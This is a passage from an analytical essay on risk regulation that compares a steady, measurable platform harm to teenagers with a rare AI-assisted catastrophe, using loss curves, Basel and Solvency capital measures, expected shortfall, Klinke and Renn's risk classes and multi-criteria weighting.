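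Regulators may also put harm that is already happening before harm that may never happen. This is hard to distinguish from measurability bias, because only existing harms leave victims to count. A better comparison is between present harms under the same law. The Commission fined AliExpress 28 months after opening its case. It took about 31 months to reach even a preliminary finding on Meta's scam advertisements, although it could count billions of views. The finding on TikTok's rabbit holes, where the damage is much harder to measure, took about 33 months. The case on Romania's election had produced no finding after 22 months. These few cases don't show that regulators enforce faster when they have good numbers.

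Political demand is the fourth explanation. Jahangir reports that several member states are moving towards bans on social media for younger users, which puts pressure on the Commission to show that its existing rules protect children. Politics can also slow cases down. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* attributed the early lack of sanctions partly to the law's complexity and partly to tensions with the United States during trade negotiations and the war in Ukraine. Neither the pressure to act nor the reasons for delay have much to do with how measurable a harm is.

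### Dread and the neglect of probability

Research on fear predicts that regulators will make the opposite mistake and give catastrophes too much attention. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised years of surveys, which found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Dread was highest for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

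Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee showed in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001) that fear can make people insensitive to probability. They asked participants how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 loss or a possible painful shock.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

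When the danger became 99 times as likely, the payment rose 18-fold for the money but by less than half for the shock. Cass Sunstein calls this pattern "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of that name. In his own experiment, law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the risk differed tenfold, their average payments differed by much less.

A regulator with the same tendency would spend almost as much on Harm B if its yearly probability were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, although the expected loss would be only a hundredth as large. The experiments involved small hypothetical payments by people with no analysts to help them, so officials may do better. But Sunstein thinks agencies are susceptible too, and in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* he lists strong emotions among the causes of their mistakes.

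The Code of Practice fits this second bias better than the first. Researchers can count discrimination by giving an AI model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, while nobody can count losses of control over superintelligent systems. Yet loss of control is one of the four specified risks and discrimination is not. Critics consider this a bias towards extreme harms at the expense of fundamental rights. But the drafters may have had reasons other than dread, such as a belief that the extreme harms were larger in expectation or more specific to the newest models.

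The two biases could also affect different stages of the same system. People who write rules can respond to dangers they imagine, but enforcers have to prove a breach. That would explain why biological weapons are so prominent in the Code while the AI Office's first known inquiries concern hacking incidents and missing documents.

### How to tell the two biases apart

Lost sleep and an AI-assisted pandemic make a useful comparison because the two biases predict opposite results for them.

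| | Easy to count | Hard to count |
|---|---|---|
| Little dread | Lost sleep, scam advertisements | Slow loss of trust in elections |
| Much dread | Grooming of children, attacks by AI agents | AI-assisted pandemic |

If risks are equal in expected harm and in the benefit of further effort, regulators biased toward what they can measure would put more effort into those in the left-hand column, and regulators influenced by dread would put more into those in the bottom row. Attacks by AI agents are in both, so the AI Office's interest in them doesn't favor either explanation.

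An experiment with officials could separate the effects. Each official would divide a fixed budget between two harms with the same average loss and equally effective safeguards. Researchers would randomly assign one harm a narrow or wide range of estimated losses and a dry or frightening description. Giving that harm more money when its range was narrow would be evidence of measurability bias, and giving it more when its description was frightening would be evidence of dread. Another version would test for probability neglect by reducing the probability to a tenth. The budget should cover only safeguards, because an official might sensibly want to spend on research first when the range is wide.

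Regulators' records could show whether such effects occur outside experiments. The Commission charged the largest platforms €58.2 million for supervising them (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*), but that total doesn't show how much went towards work on children, scams or elections. With staff hours for each subject, researchers could see whether effort rises when someone publishes the first reliable figure for a harm that has not grown, or after a shocking incident that barely changes experts' estimates of the risk. The attack on Hugging Face would be a poor test, because it both frightened people and gave the AI Office something to count.

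## Assessment methods that use more than one measure

Harm A and Harm B have equal expected losses, so comparing those losses doesn't help a regulator decide how to divide a budget between them. The worst year for Harm A brings a loss of 10,000 life-years, compared with 10 million for Harm B. Engineers, bank supervisors and policy analysts have methods that include both expected and worst-year losses, though none of these methods fully completes the comparison.

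### Loss curves

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk by the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They list each scenario in a table with its description, probability and amount of damage, and treat the whole table as the risk. They reject the definition of risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss.

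To turn the table into a curve, an assessor sorts the scenarios from least to most damaging and adds up the probabilities from the bottom row. The running total at each row is the chance of losing at least that much. Harm A and Harm B have one scenario each, so each curve has a single step.

| Life-years lost in a year | Chance with Harm A | Chance with Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | About 100% | 0.1% |
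| At least 10,000 | About 100% | 0.1% |
| At least 100,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| At least 10 million | 0 | 0.1% |
| More than 10 million | 0 | 0 |

Harm A's curve runs along the top of the chart and drops to zero after 10,000 life-years. Harm B's curve is a thousand times lower and extends a thousand times further. With linear axes, the area under each curve is the expected loss, which is the same for both harms.

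Real curves slope, because a feed does more damage in some years than in others and a pandemic can kill any number of people. The limits on multiple-death accidents are lines on this kind of chart. According to TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, engineers draw such curves mostly for deaths but also for other losses.

Kaplan and Garrick then replace the single curve with a family of curves, because an assessor may not know how often a scenario would occur. For Harm B, the assessor could use the earlier range of yearly probabilities to draw one curve at 1 in 3,160, the middle of the range, and another at 1 in 200, with 90 per cent confidence that the true frequency is no higher than 1 in 200. Changing the estimate of Harm B's frequency moves its curve up or down, and changing the estimate of how much each minor loses moves the drop in Harm A's curve left or right.

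A table can also show two dimensions of damage at once. For a 1,000-mile train journey carrying spent nuclear fuel, Kaplan and Garrick list the chance that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation after an accident. The chance that at least one person receives the smallest dose listed is about 1 in 85,000. The chance that at least a thousand people receive a thousand times that dose is about 1 in 380,000. The same layout would suit Harm A and Harm B, with the number of victims on one side and the loss per victim on the other, so an assessor would not have to choose a single meaning of severity.

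No list of scenarios is complete, and critics of the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* worried most about the accidents that nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a line for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency with Bayes's theorem, using the fact that none has happened yet. For a new technology, this is weak evidence. Suppose an assessor's best guess is that unlisted AI catastrophes happen once in 100 years, and the assessor's doubt about that rate follows an exponential distribution. After some years without one, the estimated yearly rate is

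1 ÷ (100 + years without a catastrophe).

Five uneventful years lower the estimate only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 105. The extra line is still worth including because it shows readers how much of the total is a guess. Kaplan and Garrick add that the alternatives to nuclear reactors also have unlisted dangers, so an incomplete list is not enough reason to reject reactors. This is fair, but the unlisted dangers of a new technology may be much larger than those of doing without it.

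The main weakness of loss curves is that they can cross. Harm A's curve is higher below 10,000 life-years and Harm B's is higher above that, so neither harm is simply bigger. An analyst could use a utility function to reduce each curve to one number, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this discards a great deal of information. They prefer to ask whether the safer of two designs is worth its extra cost, given what the money could achieve elsewhere, such as in car safety or drinking water. That seems the right question, but a decision-maker still has to answer it without a common scale.

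### Expected and unexpected losses in finance

Banks lose money on some borrowers every year. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a bank covers its average yearly loss, the expected loss, through the interest it charges and through provisions, money that it sets aside in advance. The formula is

expected loss = chance of default × amount owed × share not recovered.

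If borrowers owe a bank €1 billion, 1 per cent of them default each year and the bank fails to recover 40 per cent of what the defaulters owe, it should expect to lose €4 million a year.

In some years the bank will lose much more. Losses above the average are called unexpected losses, and the bank covers them with capital, its own funds. It does not hold enough capital to survive the loss of every loan, which the Basel Committee considers highly unlikely and wasteful to prepare for. Supervisors decide how often they will tolerate a bank running out of capital. The Basel II formula uses 99.9 per cent confidence, which corresponds to once in 1,000 years. If the bank in the example has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing more than €30 million in a year, it needs €4 million in provisions and €26 million in capital.

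EU insurers follow a similar rule. Under EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, the capital for existing business covers only unexpected losses, at 99.5 per cent confidence over one year. The Austrian regulator, the FMA, describes this in *Solvency Risks* as the largest yearly loss expected once in 200 years.

Harm A resembles a bank's expected loss. A legislature could charge the platform for it every year, and at €100,000 per life-year the charge would be €1 billion. Harm B resembles an unexpected loss, so in principle it requires a reserve. But the insurance rule only covers losses up to the 1-in-200-year level, so it would require no capital for Harm B, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

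### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The threshold in both sets of rules is called value at risk, the loss that a company has a stated probability of not exceeding. If Harm A takes exactly 10,000 life-years every year, its value at risk at 99 per cent is 10,000. For Harm B it is zero, even if the catastrophe would kill a billion people, because 99.9 per cent of years pass without one.

Expected shortfall corrects this by averaging the losses in the worst cases. Out of 100,000 years with Harm B, the worst 1 per cent, or 1,000 years, would include about 100 with a catastrophe. The expected shortfall at 99 per cent is therefore

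100 × 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000,000 life-years.

For Harm A it is 10,000, because every year is the same. International standards for banks' trading losses now use expected shortfall instead of value at risk.

| Years included in the average | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| All years | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Worst 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Worst 1% | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Worst 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 million |

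Depending on the row chosen, B can be as bad as A or a thousand times worse, so the choice is a value judgement. The result also depends on B's probability, which is uncertain. If that probability were 1 in 100,000 a year, B's expected shortfall for the worst 1 per cent of years would be 10,000 life-years, the same as A's.

The result also depends on the exact definition of expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several versions that agree when losses vary smoothly but can differ when losses jump, as they do in Harm B. One version averages all outcomes at least as bad as the value at risk. B's value at risk is zero, so that version averages every year and gives 10,000 instead of 1 million.

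Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions for a sensible measure and called any measure that meets them coherent. In terms of harm, they are:

- *Monotonicity:* if one harm is never smaller than another, its figure is not smaller either.
- *Subadditivity:* the figure for two harms together is no larger than the sum of their separate figures.
- *Positive homogeneity:* doubling every loss doubles the figure.
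- *Translation invariance:* adding a fixed loss raises the figure by exactly that amount.

Acerbi and Tasche show that expected shortfall, as defined here, meets all four. The expected shortfall of Harm A and Harm B together is 1,010,000 life-years, because A adds a fixed 10,000.

Value at risk fails the second condition. If 20 companies each had an AI model with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe the size of B, each company could truthfully report a value at risk of zero at 99 per cent. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 2 per cent, so the value at risk for all 20 models together would be 10 million life-years.

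Subadditivity makes more sense for money than for lives. A bank with varied loans needs less capital than the same loans would need separately, because one reserve can pay for whichever loss occurs. The expected shortfalls of the 20 models add up to 20 million life-years, but fall to about 10.2 million when the models are assessed together, although the expected number of deaths is the same. A company could therefore lower its apparent risk by having its models assessed together, as operators could under the limits on multiple-death accidents. A regulator can prevent this by using one figure for the whole industry.

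Positive homogeneity is also open to dispute, because it rules out the view that a catastrophe ten times as deadly can be more than ten times as bad.

### Applying financial methods to platforms and AI models

Banks can estimate their losses because borrowers default every year. Comparable data exist for Harm A but not for Harm B. A bank with enough capital can also absorb a loss and pay its creditors in full, but no reserve can reverse 250,000 deaths. The closest equivalents, vaccine stocks and spare hospital beds, reduce the number of deaths but do not make up for them.

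The tolerated failure rate doesn't carry over either. Basel II's rate of once in 1,000 years happens to match Harm B's probability, but supervisors can accept that rate for a single bank because other banks can take over its customers.

Assessments of widespread harms would improve if platforms, for example, reported their harm in a bad year next to the average. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has a similar rule for some banks, which must estimate the share of a loan they would fail to recover in an economic downturn, when collateral may be worth less. If a faulty update doubled Harm A once in 100 years, the expected loss would rise only from 10,000 to 10,100 life-years a year, but the expected shortfall for the worst 1 per cent of years would be 20,000 life-years.

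Broughton Micova and Calef (2023), in *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment Under the DSA*, looked for financial methods that platforms could use. The think tank CERRE published their report with support from members including Google and Amazon. They recommend three kinds of measure:

- how much of the whole system a shock to one company would affect;
- how much each company contributes to the system's total risk;
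- how well each company can withstand shocks.

They would leave the first to the European Commission and the Board for Digital Services, which see every platform's reports, and ask platforms to consider the other two.

Broughton Micova and Calef also identify the main obstacle, which is that the EU has no agreed point at which public debate or teenagers' well-being has failed, whereas failure in finance is clearly defined and can be calculated. A platform could therefore estimate how much it adds to a problem without knowing how close that problem is to a crisis.

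More recently, Hacker and colleagues drew on finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to develop four criteria for platforms and AI models. An assessor would consider the scale of the harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual losses, whether it may be irreversible, and whether complex connections could spread it unpredictably. Harm A clearly meets only the first, while Harm B could meet all four. The criteria describe the difference between the two harms well, but they have no common unit, so an assessor can't use them to calculate how much more effort B deserves.

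### Klinke and Renn's risk classes

A regulator can also choose a different strategy for each type of risk, as Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn proposed in *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). Besides probability and extent of damage, they consider how uncertain both are, how long the damage persists, how long it takes to appear, and how much public conflict the risk causes. Routine cost-benefit comparison is enough for ordinary risks with modest, well-understood effects. They sort the others into six classes named after figures from Greek mythology.

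| Class | Typical pattern | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Low probability, enormous damage | Reduce the possible damage and prepare for emergencies |
| Cyclops | Unknown probability, enormous damage | Investigate the probability and prepare for surprises |
| Pythia | Unknown probability and damage | Take precautions and contain the risk |
| Pandora's box | Widespread and persistent damage, uncertain causes | Take precautions and develop substitutes |
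| Cassandra | High probability and damage, long delay | Raise awareness and make long-term commitments |
| Medusa | Little damage according to experts, much public alarm | Do research and build trust through discussion |

Harm B is a Sword of Damocles because its probability is assumed to be 1 in 1,000. A real assessor would have only a wide range for the probability, which would make the harm a Cyclops and give the assessor good reason to pay for laboratory trials and counts of near misses. Loss of control over AI systems is closer to Pythia, because experts disagree about the possible damage as well as the probability.

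Harm A is harder to classify because researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. Under the assumed figures, it is an ordinary risk for which cost-benefit analysis is enough. It belongs in the Cassandra class if the worst effects appear years later, or in the Medusa class if the average effect is close to zero and parents are alarmed anyway. A platform would prefer the Medusa class, because the strategy for that class consists mostly of research and discussion.

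The classes help show that A and B may need different kinds of work, but they do not determine how much of each. A regulator could classify both harms correctly and still not know whether to hire ten more people to count near misses or ten more to study sleep.

### Multi-criteria analysis

Multi-criteria analysis ranks options. The analyst chooses the criteria, scores each option on every criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and gives each criterion a weight. The analyst then multiplies the scores by the weights, adds up the results for each option, and checks whether modest changes in the weights would alter the ranking.

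Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. A gentler feed would halve Harm A, and a safeguard on AI models would halve the probability of Harm B. Each would save an expected 5,000 life-years a year. In the worst 1 per cent of years, the feed would lower the average loss by 5,000 life-years and the safeguard would lower it by 500,000. The feed's results would be much easier to check than the safeguard's.

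| Criterion | Weight | Gentler feed | AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected life-years saved | 40% | 100 | 100 |
| Life-years saved in the worst 1% of years | 30% | 1 | 100 |
| Ease of checking the results | 30% | 90 | 20 |
| **Weighted total** | | **67.3** | **76** |

The safeguard wins, but if the regulator shifts 10 percentage points of weight from the worst years to ease of checking, the feed wins by 76.2 to 68. A regulator can have good reasons to prefer a measure it can test and correct, although the third criterion may look like measurability bias. Stating the weight lets critics see how much that preference matters and argue for a lower weight.

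The weights depend on the scales. Suppose the regulator adds a third option, a stronger safeguard that eliminates Harm B. This raises the top of the scales to 10,000 expected life-years and 1 million life-years in the worst years. The first safeguard's scores on both criteria fall from 100 to 50, and the feed's fall to 50 for expected life-years and 0.5 for the worst years. If the regulator keeps the original weights, the feed now scores about 47 and the first safeguard 41, which reverses their order even though neither option has changed.

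To set weights, the analyst should ask how much a move from the bottom to the top of one scale is worth compared with the same move on another, and ask again whenever a scale changes. Asking in general how important it is to prevent catastrophes does not produce usable weights.

The example also counts some of the benefit twice, because the lives that the safeguard saves contribute to both expected life-years and the results for the worst years. Adding up scores lets a strong result on one criterion compensate for a terrible result on another. If a measure would violate a fundamental right, the regulator should exclude it before scoring.

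### Dividing a limited budget

Critics can object that separate measures only postpone the comparison. When a regulator divides its money or staff, it implicitly sets a rate of exchange between steady and catastrophic losses. If it funds a programme that saves 2,500 expected life-years in Harm B instead of an equally expensive one that saves 5,000 in Harm A, and has no other reason for the choice, it is valuing a life-year in B at least twice as highly as one in A. A regulator that uses a loss curve or a risk class still has to make that judgement.

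The objection is correct, but using separate measures makes the judgement visible. Suppose a regulator gives 99 per cent of the weight to expected loss and 1 per cent to the expected shortfall for the worst 1 per cent of years.

Harm A: 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 10,000

Harm B: 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 19,900

Anyone can see that this small weight makes B count almost twice as much as A, and can object if they think that is too much or too little. On the five-by-five risk matrix, A scored 20 and B scored 5 because of how the categories were numbered, although nobody had decided that A was four times as important.

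Using separate measures can also make some judgements about their relative weight unnecessary. If one of two equally expensive safeguards saves more expected life-years and also reduces the losses in the worst years by more, it is the better choice whatever the weights. The regulator needs weights only to choose between options when neither is better on both measures.

The regulator should publish its weights before it knows which option they favour. Otherwise, an official who already wanted the AI safeguard could choose weights that favour it. In the multi-criteria example, the worst years and ease of checking share 60 percentage points of the weight, and the safeguard comes out ahead if the worst years get more than about 25 of them.
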